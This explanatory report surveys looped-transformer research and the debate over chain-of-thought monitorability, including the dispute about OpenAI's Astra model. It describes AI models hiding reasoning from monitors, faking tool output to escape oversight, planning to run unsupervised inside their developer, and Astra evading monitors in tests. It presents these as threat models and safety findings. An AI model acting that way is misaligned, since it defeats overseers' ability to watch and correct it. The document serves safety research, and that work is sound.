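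### How training shapes what a loop shows

Looped models should be easier to decode than standard ones in one respect. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) points out that every loop ends at the same place in the network as the final one. The output step can therefore read each loop's state directly, whereas it never learned to read the middle layers of a standard transformer. However, what it decodes from each loop depends on what training rewarded.

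Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, tested this with a four-layer block and up to six loops. Their models calculated expressions with up to ten operations, in arithmetic that wraps around at 23. Training scored the model's prediction after every loop:

loss = π(1)·loss(1) + π(2)·loss(2) + … + π(6)·loss(6)

Here loss(t) is the error after loop t, and the weights π add up to 1. With equal weights, models needed 4.5 loops on average to reach 95% accuracy. When the first loop had a weight of 30% and later loops mostly had less, models needed 2.5. The design and the problems were the same, so the number of loops a model needs depends partly on how its training weights the loops.

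The team also let models stop as soon as they were confident enough. One model got every answer right with an average of 1.26 loops. Every problem takes at least one loop, so at least 74% must have ended after the first. If expressions of each length were equally common, some of these had eight or more operations. Models stayed uncertain for more loops on harder problems, which fits the idea of successive steps, but each loop evidently doesn't correspond to a single step.

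This kind of training rewards the final answer after every loop and never an intermediate result. That pushes a model to do as much as possible in the first loop, so later loops will look like refinement even if each answer took several steps. The same could be true of Ouro, whose training also scored predictions after each loop.

Ouro has a learned gate that determines when to stop looping, but the number of loops it chooses may not match the number of steps a question takes. The probabilities from such a gate also serve as the weights π during training, so the gate changes the hidden states it is meant to evaluate. When Popescu and colleagues froze a model trained this way and fitted a new gate to it, the trade-off between accuracy and loops did not improve. New gates worked well on models trained with π held fixed, so the problem was mainly in the hidden states. On six general benchmarks,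 simple stopping rules did about as well as the gates of the two Ouro models. The rules scored higher in five of twelve comparisons, mostly by small margins and in single runs.

A small looped model has since shown a pattern that neither account predicts. Lam-Muir (2026), in *The Ignition Is Real, and It Lives at the Readout*, trained a model with 30 million parameters on 2,000 invented facts, following a published recipe that appears to be Kohli and colleagues'. The right answer typically ranked first after one loop on one-hop questions and after four loops on ten-hop questions. Its lead over the best wrong answer typically jumped by 6.4 to 9.6 logits in a single loop, which multiplies its odds against that answer by at least 600. Gradual refinement would not produce such a jump, but the intermediate entities did not meet the study's criterion for being readable after any loop.

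The model took ten hops in four loops, or two or three hops per loop, so some of the intermediate entities may have appeared and disappeared before a loop ended, and Lam-Muir decoded only the state at the end of each loop. The result is also tentative because it comes from a single-author preprint about one small artificial world, and the two training runs compared had the same random seed. Lam-Muir also withdraws an earlier interpretation in the preprint after further checks.

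### Training hidden steps on written ones

Developers can train a model to produce readable steps instead of relying on them to emerge. Fan, Svete and Lee (2026) did this in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*, using a method they call LOTUS. They insert 150 blank positions between the question and the answer, in six blocks of 25. Each block stands for one step of a written solution, and six steps are enough for 99% of GSM8K problems. The whole model then loops six times over these positions.

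After the last loop, the output step reads every blank position at once, and training compares the result with the written solution:

loss = loss(answer) + λ·loss(steps)

The number λ sets how much the steps count. If the first step of a problem is 10 × 3 = 30, the first block learns to produce the tokens of that equation. But when the model answers a question, it writes the answer directly from the blocks' hidden states, without turning the blocks into text.

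The table gives accuracy on GSM8K in percent, after training on 385,000 problems of the same kind.

| Starting model | Immediate answer | LOTUS | Written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 19.1 | 44.1 | 42.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 28.8 | 57.3 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 38.3 | 70.0 | 71.5 |

LOTUS came close to written reasoning at all three sizes, while two earlier methods that had nearly matched it with GPT-2 were about six and nine points behind with the largest model. LOTUS was also faster. The largest model took 133 milliseconds for its hidden steps and 339 to write them as equations. With steps written as full sentences, the times were 141 and 964 milliseconds, and accuracy was about 68% either way.

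Most of the gain doesn't depend on readable steps. Without the second term of the loss, which trains the model on known steps, the largest model still scored 63.3%, 25 points more than with immediate answers. Adding that term raised the score by another 6.7 points and made the hidden states much more readable. The simple decoder's top candidate was the right token of the written solution at 70.9% of the positions, compared with 9.4% for a model trained only on the answer.

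The method needs a written solution for every training problem, and Fan and colleagues tested it only on mathematics. The readable blocks also don't show that the loops took the steps in order, because training checks all six blocks together after the last loop. When the team ran the largest model for fewer loops than in training, accuracy rose from 22.7% with one loop to 40%, 55% and 63.5% with two, three and four. This could be because longer problems need more loops, or because every problem benefits a little from each loop. Separate results for problems with two, three and four steps would help to decide between these explanations, as would decoding each block after every loop.

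### Readable steps and the steps a model uses

Even if Lennon appeared after the first loop and Ono after the second, the model might not have used Lennon to find Ono. The title *Imagine* could make Lennon appear in any context, while the model reaches Ono through a direct association between her and the song. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) makes this point about looped models, calling logit lens results "representational rather than causal evidence".

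Many problems have more than one valid solution, so LOTUS looked for numbers that occur only in a solution absent from the training data. In 64% of cases, such a number was among the top five candidates at some blank position. If the states contain parts of two solutions, decoding them can't show which one led to the answer.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, studied this problem in two related designs, Coconut and CODI. Both pass the top-layer state on as the next input rather than looping in depth. The full-bandwidth transformer also passes this state on, but it does so alongside written words, while Coconut and CODI do so at six hidden steps before the answer. Both learn from written solutions.

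Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that the models almost always gave the same answers on two sets of logic puzzles when they skipped all the hidden steps. Earlier researchers had credited these steps with searching several paths at once. Dilgren and Wiegreffe then trained models that could answer immediately, after hidden steps or after written steps. On the puzzles, accuracy with hidden steps differed by at most 0.4 points from accuracy with immediate answers, so the advantage reported earlier probably came from training.

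On arithmetic word problems, cutting off the hidden steps did change the answers of models trained only to use them. For these models, the researchers worked backwards from the answer and checked whether the numbers in a known solution were among the top ten candidates at earlier steps. They counted numbers from the question as available, and found a complete solution for 65% to 93% of right answers and 24% to 36% of wrong ones. Solutions to unrelated problems turned up only 2% to 8% of the time, so a loose criterion does not explain the matches.

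Dilgren and Wiegreffe also ran a test that didn't require a known solution. They guessed a step from the decoded numbers, changed one of its inputs in the question and checked whether the decoded result changed accordingly. In the most readable model, they could verify a full chain of steps for 93% of correct answers if at least one of three checks per step had to succeed, and for 67% if all three did. The checks show that the hidden result depends on the question, but not that the answer depends on the hidden result, which the researchers don't claim. They also note that training on written solutions may have made these models readable.

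To show that a model uses a hidden result, a researcher has to change that result while keeping the question the same. Dilgren and Wiegreffe describe such an experiment by Cywiński and colleagues on CODI. In three-step problems, the third and fifth hidden states held the first two intermediate results, and swapping states between runs confirmed that the model needed them.

For the Lennon question, the experimenter could run a looped model on a description of Bruce Springsteen, save the state that represents him after the first loop, and use it to replace the state at "Imagine" after the first loop. If the second loop looks up the spouse of the person identified in the first, the model should answer "Patti Scialfa". Any other change from "Yoko Ono" would be weak evidence, since any disturbance could cause it. The description should leave out Springsteen's songs, because otherwise the model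 might link a song directly to his wife. Fu and colleagues' repair of the bridge entity comes close to this test, and in their small model the second loop did depend on what the first had passed on.

An unchanged answer after the swap would be more informative in Ouro than in Huginn. Huginn receives the question again at every loop, so it could find Lennon a second time and undo the change, while Ouro passes on only its hidden states. In Ouro, the swap has to come after the first loop. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* notes that Ouro's state before then is just the embedded prompt, so changing it would amount to asking a different question.

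## How much unreadable computation each remedy adds

Decoding hidden states gives only a partial view of what a looped model computes. People who oversee models therefore rely mostly on the text a model writes before its answer. *Monitoring Monitorability*, from OpenAI, reports that even a weak monitoring model does better when it can read the chain of thought. Back attention, feedback, looping and added layers all let a model compute more between readable steps, so more of its reasoning can stay out of the text.

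### Why a long calculation has to appear in the text

Korbak and colleagues base their case for monitoring on the transformer's structure, which lets a result return to the lowest layer only as a written token. For a calculation that needs 100 sequential layers, a 32-layer model has to run at least four times and write at least three tokens in between. Meaningless tokens don't get around this limit because they only allow more parallel computation.

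The argument applies only to reasoning that takes many dependent steps. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) expect that much of what people fear most from AI models would require such reasoning. To get itself running unsupervised inside the company that built it, for example, a model would probably have to develop a plan and revise it several times. A standard transformer would have to write out some of that planning as text.

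### Measuring the longest hidden path

Counting layers only roughly measures how much a model can compute between readable points, because "layer" has no agreed definition and some kinds of layer do more than others. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead break the whole computation into simple operations on one or two numbers. They draw it as a graph that connects each operation to the ones whose results it uses, and they mark the points people can read, normally the tokens of the prompt and the output. The opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path from one readable point to the next.

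The same function can have many such graphs, and the definition uses the shallowest one of reasonable size. The size limit rules out a huge table of answers to every possible input. Finding the shallowest graph is impractical, so the published figures are upper bounds, taken from graphs that researchers could write down.

Operations that don't depend on each other count together as one step. Adding eight numbers takes three steps, because four pairs can be added at the same time, then two, then one. Adding n numbers takes log₂ n steps, rounded up. Such sums make up most of a transformer's depth.

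Google's Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers. In 22 of them, attention covers only the nearest 512 tokens, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues count 169 operations for each. The other four cover the whole text and take 151 + 2·log₂ T operations each, where T is the number of tokens. With 48 more operations for input and output and a maximum text of 32,768 tokens (2 to the power of 15), the total is

22 × 169 + 4 × (151 + 2 × 15) + 48 = 4,490

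The largest Gemma 3 model, with 62 layers, has an opaque serial depth of 11,662 operations. Doubling the length of the text adds only eight operations in the smallest model and 20 in the largest, so a standard model can write thousands of tokens of reasoning with almost no increase in its opaque serial depth.

The team also wrote a program that calculates these bounds automatically, though its figures for Gemma 3 are about 28% higher than those worked out by hand. It gave 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, so the team concluded that mixture-of-experts models probably have less depth. That comparison is weak, because the first model had 28 layers and a text of 512 tokens, while Gemma had 48 layers and its maximum text length of 128,000 tokens. In the newer Gemma 4 family, the mixture-of-experts model, which uses about 4 billion of its 26 billion parameters per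 token, has a higher bound (21,235) than the 31-billion-parameter model (13,750).

### The remedies compared

For each remedy, applied to a 32-layer model, the table gives the longest chain of layer applications that doesn't pass through a written token. The Gemma figures count much smaller operations.

| Design | Longest chain | Layer applications | Multiple of standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 32 | 32 | 1 |
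| Middle 16 layers run twice | 8 + 2 × 16 + 8 | 48 | 1.5 |
| Back attention into layer 6 | 32 + 1 + 26 | 59 | 1.8 |
| Twice as many distinct layers | 2 × 32 | 64 | 2 |
| Middle 16 layers run 4 times | 8 + 4 × 16 + 8 | 80 | 2.5 |
| Middle 16 layers run 32 times | 8 + 32 × 16 + 8 | 528 | 16.5 |
| Top-layer feedback to every tenth token, over 1,000 tokens | 100 × 32 | 3,200 | 100 |
| Feedback from layer 18 to layer 13 of the next token, over 1,000 tokens | 12 + 1,000 × 6 + 14 | 6,026 | 188 |
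| Top-layer feedback to the next token, over 1,000 tokens | 1,000 × 32 | 32,000 | 1,000 |

The back attention row is the total for the first pass, the extra attention step and the second pass from layer 6. This row and the looped rows are calculated on the assumption that each pass keeps its own KV cache. If later loops overwrite what earlier loops stored, the chain can grow with the length of the text.

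With back attention, or with two or four loops, the 32-layer model stays within the depth range of existing standard models. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, the same number the four-loop version runs. Running the block 32 times goes far beyond that, but the chain of computation still has a fixed maximum length.

With feedback, the chain gets longer with every token. The model still writes 1,000 readable tokens, but they no longer interrupt the chain because the hidden states carry information past them. Feedback between nearby middle layers, similar to what Cai and colleagues tested, adds six layer applications per token, while feedback from the top layer to the bottom adds all 32.

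### When hidden states might count as readable

These figures rest on the assumption that every hidden state is unreadable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this assumption matters. DiffusionGemma is a version of Gemma 4 that starts with a block of 256 random tokens and revises the whole block in up to 48 rounds, instead of writing one token after another. Each round passes the current tokens and one vector per position to the next round. The vector is an average of all token embeddings, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each token, much like the average that DiscoLoop adds between loops.

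If these vectors are unreadable, the longest path runs through all 48 rounds and the bound is 608,016 operations, 28.6 times the 21,235 of the corresponding Gemma 4 model. If they are readable, the bound is 23,571 operations, 1.1 times that of the Gemma 4 model. The higher bound is a worst case, since the model usually stops after 12 to 16 rounds.

To find out which is closer to the truth, the researchers removed most of the information from the vectors. Keeping only the eight most probable tokens at each position, or only those with a probability above 3%, was enough to maintain the model's benchmark scores. The tokens above 3% were mostly early guesses at the final text, for the same position or a nearby one. Many of the eight most probable tokens made no sense, which the researchers attribute to the model often giving nearly all the probability to its top choice. Monitoring also worked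 about as well on DiffusionGemma as on Gemma 4.

This is good evidence that DiffusionGemma does much less unreadable computation than the higher bound suggests. The evidence doesn't apply to ordinary looped models, which pass on the full hidden state. DiscoLoop passes on both that state and an average of embeddings, so someone who reads only the average could miss whatever else the state contains. Engels and colleagues note that DiffusionGemma's design pushes the vectors towards word embeddings, and warn that a different design or heavy training on task success could make them much harder to read.

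Reading each intermediate state also doesn't show how the model got from one to the next. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a diffusion model whose text first reads "The answer is 8" and then "The answer is 7". A reader can see that the model changed its answer, but not why.

### A rule that developers can apply before training

Tests like these require a finished model. In autumn 2026, Sheffield and colleagues at Redwood Research proposed a stricter rule that requires only the design, the training plan and the intended use. They count an output as readable if the model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people can understand, such as text, code or images. Since then, the model must not have gained new kinds of output, and its developers must not have changed it to treat the tokens as some other kind of data. Training also must not send error signals back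 through the output to adjust the model. They call the measure NLS depth because outputs rooted in natural language separate the stretches of hidden computation.

Under both definitions, a written chain of thought normally counts as readable, and looping multiplies the depth of whatever it repeats. The definitions differ on some intermediate cases.

| What the model passes on | Brown-Cohen and colleagues | Sheffield and colleagues |
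|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning that training has garbled | May no longer count as readable | Readable |
| An average of several token embeddings, in a model with ordinary training | Readable | Unreadable |
| DiffusionGemma's tokens and vectors | Readable if tests support it | Unreadable |
| Top-layer states, as in Coconut | Depends on training, often unreadable | Unreadable |

LOTUS's hidden blocks mostly decode to the right reasoning steps, so they might pass a readability test. But under Sheffield's rule they would count as unreadable, because training sends error signals back through them.

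Sheffield's rule is easier to apply in advance, but it doesn't account for later evidence that a model is more or less readable than its NLS depth suggests. A model whose written reasoning has turned into gibberish keeps a low NLS depth, while DiffusionGemma has a high one however well people can read it. This may be acceptable when deciding which models to train, since no tests exist yet, but the tests are more informative for judging a finished model.

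Operations unrelated to reasoning can also raise NLS depth. Twice in each of its 61 layers, DeepSeek-V4-Pro repeatedly rescales a set of 16 numbers. This uses no learned parameters, but each time it adds about 100 operations to the longest path, or about 12,200 in all. Sheffield and colleagues acknowledge this flaw in their definition.

### Why the numbers need a common unit

For a standard transformer, Sheffield and colleagues give the approximation

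NLS depth ≈ L × (4·log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

where L is the number of layers, d the width of the hidden state and S the length of the text, with both logarithms rounded up. A model with a width of 4,096 and a text of 8,192 tokens has 4 × 12 + 13 + 17 = 78 operations per layer. Brown-Cohen's figures for Gemma 3 work out at 173 to 188 per layer. Sheffield's are lower mainly because a single operation can be any function of two 32-bit numbers, which lets them merge several steps into one. They also let more of the work run in parallel. For Gemma 3 1B, they get 1,954 instead of 4,490.

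*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes a third way of counting, from Fabien Roger, which uses serial operations. Roger considers that a model reasons mainly in text if every path of more than 100,000 serial operations passes through readable words. Roger estimates that a single pass of GPT-3, which has 96 layers, takes about 400 operations, or roughly four per layer.

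The model with 32 loops makes 528 layer applications, which come to about 2,200 operations by Roger's method, 41,000 by Sheffield's and 95,000 by Brown-Cohen's. A threshold set with one method therefore doesn't apply to counts made with another. Top-layer feedback over 1,000 tokens exceeds 100,000 operations by all three methods. Sheffield and colleagues recommend that companies with secret designs report their model's depth as a multiple of a public model's, calculated in the same way.

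Multiples also make it easier to compare a new design with past progress. The depth of open models has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters they use per token. Sheffield and colleagues estimate that depth will rise by a factor of about 1.22 a year if training computation keeps growing fivefold a year. At that rate, standard models would need about 14 years to become 16.5 times as deep and 34 years to become 1,000 times as deep.

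### Depth and ability

A longer hidden path allows longer reasoning, but the model still has to learn to use it. Huginn, for example, did badly on school mathematics when it wrote no steps, even at 32 loops. Ability can also rise a great deal with no change in depth. Jin and colleagues achieved this by tuning Qwen3 8B with a small add-on.

Depth is a cruder measure than a direct test of what a model can do without a chain of thought, but developers can calculate it before they spend money on training. Sheffield and colleagues support direct tests but point out that the results depend on how the testers bring out the ability. Without any tuning, a model may not try hard or may hide what it can do, while heavy tuning may teach it something new. The tests also come too late to influence the choice of design.

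Sebastian Raschka objects to singling out looping because repeated layers add hidden computation just as ordinary layers do, and a larger model could also need fewer written steps. The post on Astra agrees that a looped model is no more worrying than a standard one of equal depth, but its author still worries more about looped models because developers might be able to raise the loop count after training, which they can't do with distinct layers. It is unclear how far this would work, since Kohli and colleagues' small models benefited from extra loops while Prairie and colleagues' language models hardly did. Sheffield and colleagues therefore want developers to track both the greatest depth a model uses in practice and the greatest depth at which it would still work well.

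### Whether the bound is low enough

Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute has asked experts in circuit complexity, the theory behind opaque serial depth, about this kind of argument. So far they agree that limiting depth helps only if the limit is very low. Irving calls a limit in the hundreds "a fake bound". The post that quotes him interprets this as hundreds of layers. That range would include the model with 32 loops, and the largest standard models would come close to it.

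The theory supports Irving's scepticism in one respect. Merrill and Sabharwal conclude that adding depth solves certain problems more efficiently than writing more reasoning steps, so a few hidden layers could replace a lot of text. On the other side, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues describe a single pass as a circuit of fixed depth, which can solve only a limited class of problems however wide it is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that, if some widely held conjectures are true, shallow circuits can't solve certain planning problems. But these limits apply as problems grow indefinitely. They don't show that a plan to deceive a monitor, which may be quite short, needs more than 80 layers.

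A better reason for confidence is that current models do so badly without written steps, for example on Greenblatt's four-hop questions. The practical limit is evidently much lower than the theoretical one, at least for recalling facts. But the practical limit depends on training as well as depth, so it could rise without any change in the design.

A model may also need only a little hidden reasoning to escape oversight. The post on Astra gives the example of a model that fakes the output of a software tool. If the model can work out how to do that without writing anything revealing, it may be able to do the rest of its planning where nobody is monitoring it.

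### Text that people can read but shouldn't trust

Under both definitions, a written token counts as readable even if the text misrepresents how the model reached its answer. In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, the speaker says that researchers have often looked for misleading reasoning on tasks that models could do without writing anything, but that on really difficult tasks, models need the text to reach the answer and it is often faithful. Similarly, Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite stress tests in which models that needed a chain of thought struggled to hide from a monitor what they were doing.

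This reply depends on hidden computation being limited. The more a model can compute between tokens, the fewer tasks require it to write out its reasoning, and when it doesn't need the text, what it writes need not reflect how it reached its answer. The evidence for faithfulness on hard tasks therefore supports keeping depth low, but it doesn't show that a much deeper model would be faithful.

Training can also damage the text without changing the depth. OpenAI investigated whether it had done this by accidentally letting a grader see some models' chains of thought. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* argues that the effect on the grader could have been too small for OpenAI's methods to detect but still large enough to cause substantial harm. One way to check for hidden meanings is to paraphrase the reasoning and see whether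 it remains equally useful. Sheffield and colleagues cite such a test from Anthropic, in which a model trained on paraphrased reasoning did about as well as one trained on the original.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises developers to prefer designs that need a chain of thought for long reasoning, other things being equal, until methods for reading hidden states give similar insight. Redwood Research wants companies to publish externally verified information about their designs, including opaque serial depth. The depth reported would be useful only if it covered the whole text a model writes, not just one token, because feedback can increase the depth with every token.

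## The dispute over recurrent depth in a deployed model

The developers of Huginn, Ouro and Loopie published how many layers their models have and how often they repeat them. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model at the time, on 3 September 2026 without these figures. Two days earlier, a news report had claimed that Astra loops some of its layers. Researchers have since argued about whether it does and how much looping would matter.

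The claim comes from The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, attributes it to one anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, The Information compared OpenAI's approach with Huginn's and reported that OpenAI was limiting its use of recurrence to keep the chain of thought readable.

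Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, soon replied on X. He called the reporting "confused" and wrote that the depth of the computation graph in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. He also wrote that chain-of-thought monitoring was fragile and getting weaker, but for reasons that don't depend on changes in architecture.

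This reply neither confirms nor denies that Astra has loops, as both Hashim and Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* point out. Kahn (2026), however, treats the loops as fact in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future* and reports that OpenAI researchers said the company had limited their use. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputes the story, without specifying which part. Raschka thinks it highly likely that Astra uses some form of looping but stresses that OpenAI has not confirmed it.

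Pachocki promised more details of the architecture, according to Kahn. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which the company revised several times up to 29 September, has a short section on data and training that doesn't mention layers or loops. Whether Astra uses loops, how many it uses and how it stores earlier states therefore remain unconfirmed.

### What a factor of two allows

OpenAI has also kept GPT-4's number of layers secret. The blog Astral Codex Ten assumes 120 for illustration. If that were right, Astra could run 60 to 240 layers per token. Both a model with 240 distinct layers and one that runs 60 layers four times would fit Pachocki's statement. The post on Astra's architecture guesses three or four loops, assuming that the stack without loops is somewhat shallower than GPT-4's.

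Pachocki didn't say whether the figure covers one token or a whole answer. The difference would matter if Astra's loops shared a KV cache, because the hidden computation could then grow with every token. There is no direct evidence that they share one.

### The argument from equal depth

In his reply, Pachocki treats depth as what matters, whether it comes from repeated or distinct layers. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a harmful plan that takes 1,000 layers of processing to work out. A model with either 1,000 distinct layers or 100 layers run ten times could keep such a plan out of its chain of thought.

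On this view, a sharp rise in depth is the reason to worry. GPT-2 had 48 layers and GPT-3 had 96, an increase that nobody treated as a threat to monitoring. If OpenAI has now gone from 120 layers to 180 by repeating some of them, the model should be no harder to monitor than one with 180 distinct layers. The post on Astra's architecture tentatively suggests that the looped model might even be slightly easier to monitor, because shared parameters restrict what it can compute.

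Raschka takes the same view of looping. He adds in a longer article that more capable models tend to write shorter reasoning because they make fewer mistakes and backtrack less. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna uses 80% more tokens than the larger GPT-5.6 Sol to reach similar performance, yet Raschka doubts that anyone considers Sol much less interpretable. This is a fair warning against judging a model by the length of its reasoning, but it is based on an impression of the two models rather than a test of how well monitors do with each.

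The argument is strong, since both definitions of opaque serial depth also count a repeated layer the same as a distinct one. But it applies only to the depth at which a model currently runs, and OpenAI's critics are mostly worried about future increases in depth.

### Whether OpenAI could raise the loop count later

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, welcomed the figure but replied that it would be equally true of a model with a "dial" that OpenAI had set low for now. The post on Astra's architecture quotes him asking whether OpenAI could deploy Astra at a much greater depth, perhaps after a little fine-tuning, and whether it would then perform correspondingly better. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, takes a similar position in it-daily's *New Reasoning Technique in OpenAI's Astra Model Alarms AI Safety Experts*. He did not know whether Astra's chain of thought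 was much harder to monitor, but he thought OpenAI could increase the recurrence until monitoring no longer worked.

Open models differ in how much they benefit from extra loops. Huginn can make use of 64 loops after training, even though it seldom ran that many during training, while Prairie and colleagues' language models hardly benefited from extra loops. Astra would probably behave more like Huginn if OpenAI trained it with a wide range of loop counts, and more like Prairie and colleagues' models if OpenAI always trained it with the same small number.

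Even if developers could increase the number of loops at will, each extra loop would add computation to every token. Astral Codex Ten notes that, with a fixed computing budget, a model that loops more can write fewer tokens of reasoning, so a developer has to balance the two. The blog infers that OpenAI found the best balance at a low number of loops. That balance depends on the price of computation and on current training methods, and either could change.

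The post on Astra's architecture expresses doubt that twice GPT-4's depth is enough for a model to reliably deceive its monitors, but suggests that 10 or 20 times might be. It also cites a rough estimate by Joey Yudelson that six to eight times as many layers would double a model's ability to avoid detection in SHADE-Arena, a test of hidden sabotage. Yudelson derived this from measurements of what models can do without written reasoning. Repeated layers would probably have a weaker effect than distinct ones, so the estimate may overstate the danger of adding loops.

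### Pressure on other developers

Several experts who spoke to Kahn worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating one of the AI industry's few red lines. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, told Pachocki that others might go further even if OpenAI didn't. He urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability, with detailed technical specifications.

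Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra is hard to monitor*, also fears a race to the bottom and wants rules to prevent it if necessary. He worries that a false belief could start the race, since developers who think OpenAI has already given up on readable reasoning would have less reason to preserve it in their own models. Pachocki wrote that he replied for the same reason, to prevent "a race into unmonitorability".

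The strength of this pressure depends on how much developers gain from looping. Kahn cites studies in which looped models matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. The comparisons at equal computing power suggest a much smaller advantage, if any, and the newest large open models run their layers only twice. Developers therefore have some reason to use a few loops, but so far little reason to use hundreds.

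Kahn mentions another possible incentive: hidden reasoning would make it harder for competitors to train on a model's chain of thought. But OpenAI doesn't need loops for this. Raschka notes that the company has hidden most of the chain of thought from users since o1, its first reasoning model.

Little is certain about other laboratories' plans. The Turkish news site Mynet, in *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zekâ tekniği endişe yarattı*, relays a TechCrunch article that cites The Information as saying that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have discussed the technique. This is third-hand, and discussing a technique doesn't mean using it. Neither company appears to have publicly stated a position on recurrent depth. Researchers from both signed the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues in favour of preserving readable reasoning, but the paper doesn't commit their employers to anything.

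### What Astra can do without writing

If Astra does much more hidden computation than earlier models, it should do better when it has to answer immediately. Greenblatt wrote that it seemed able to solve hard competition mathematics "entirely in its head", according to Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026).

Before the release, the UK AI Security Institute measured this on mathematics problems, using the time people need to solve them. Mowshowitz reports a result of about 30 minutes for Astra, by far the best of any GPT model, and would have expected five to nine minutes from its general ability. If 1.3 times as many layers double this time, as estimated, a gap of that size would require about 1.6 to 2 times as many layers.

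Loops are only one possible explanation for this result. The institute had little time to run the tests, and it warned that some of the problems may have appeared in Astra's training, which would inflate its score. The estimate of 1.3 is also uncertain, and outside researchers can't easily repeat the measurement because OpenAI doesn't offer the public a setting that switches Astra's reasoning off.

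### LatentMathBench

A benchmark called LatentMathBench tests long calculations with randomly generated problems, so a model can't have seen the answers before. Each problem in the first version gives starting values for four variables and then changes them line by line. One example starts with a = 8, b = 9, c = 2 and d = 3 and continues:

b = b − d

d = a + 1

b = b − c

c = d − b

After these lines, b is 4, c is 5 and d is 9. The example goes on for 20 lines, and the model has to give the final value of d. Its instructions are to calculate each new value as it reads and then output only the final number.

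The benchmark required models to answer without writing out any reasoning. Most of the other OpenAI models have a setting that turns reasoning off. For Astra, the benchmark used a prompt that discourages reasoning and checked each response for reasoning tokens, finding none. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 are missing from the results because the company's service blocked the requests.

The author compared how long problems can get before each model gets fewer than half of them right. Astra's limit was about four times that of the next best OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and seven times that of GPT-4.

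The author later corrected the interpretation of these results. On some long problems with only one variable, Astra could predict the answer statistically without carrying out all the steps. Multiplication and division make this easier because they can't produce every possible value, so some answers are more likely. The author added two versions without these operations. One only swaps values between variables, and the other uses addition, subtraction and xor, which compares two numbers bit by bit. All the models did worse on the new versions, but Astra still handled problems roughly three times as long as the other models could.

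Astra's lead therefore doesn't come only from the tricks the author found. The author sees it as a sign that the depth of the computation graph, however OpenAI defines it, is a poor guide to how many steps a model can take without writing. That seems right, because if every step needed the same number of layers and had to wait for the previous one, a model at most twice as deep as GPT-4 could take at most about twice as many steps, not seven times as many.

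But this doesn't show that Astra has loops or that Pachocki's figure is wrong. GPT-4 may have used only a few of its layers for this kind of calculation, and experiments by Jin and colleagues suggest that training can teach a model to use more of them. A model can also do some steps at the same time. In the example, the second line doesn't depend on the first, and a model can combine a series of swaps in groups instead of following them one by one. The version with addition, subtraction and xor on a single variable leaves the least room for parallel steps, so the author considers it the best test of purely sequential calculation.

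Astra's lead over Sol is even harder to interpret. If Pachocki's statement also covers Sol, Sol could have half the depth of GPT-4 and Astra could have twice the depth of GPT-4. Astra would then be four times as deep as Sol, and depth alone could account for the lead.

The author designed the problems with a shared cache in mind, since such a cache would let a model carry a calculation from line to line. But a shared cache normally allows this only once a model starts to write, so the test would reveal a shared cache only if OpenAI's system read the prompt in order. The arrangement of the problem matters too. In a similar test by another forum user, models managed far fewer steps, and a commenter suggests this is because the steps needed first came nearer the end of the text.

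### OpenAI's findings on monitorability

OpenAI acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra has more control over its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra sometimes evaded monitoring in tests that instructed it to do so. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card on a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models.

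According to the overview, the finding rests mostly on tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can conceal reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, so it thinks the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. In other OpenAI tests, Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. Tomek Korbak, who has since joined OpenAI's side of the debate, adds that monitors still work reliably when they read both the model's reasoning and its actions.

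Mowshowitz thinks this is too reassuring and that people should already trust the monitors less. The two sides also disagree about what caused the decline. Korbak attributes it to a jump in intelligence, not to changes in architecture or to training that directly penalized what the model wrote in its chain of thought. Mowshowitz agrees that greater ability explains much of the drop but thinks it was too large to fit the earlier trend. He suspects something else changed, with recurrent depth as one of several candidates.

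The published results don't settle the dispute. Part of the decline comes from Astra writing less, which either extra depth or better training could explain. Another part comes from its greater control over its written reasoning. When OpenAI gave models instructions about how to write their reasoning, Astra followed them in 60.9% of medium-length chains of thought and Sol in 16.1%. Extra depth doesn't obviously produce this control, although a model that depends less on its written reasoning may be able to change it more easily.

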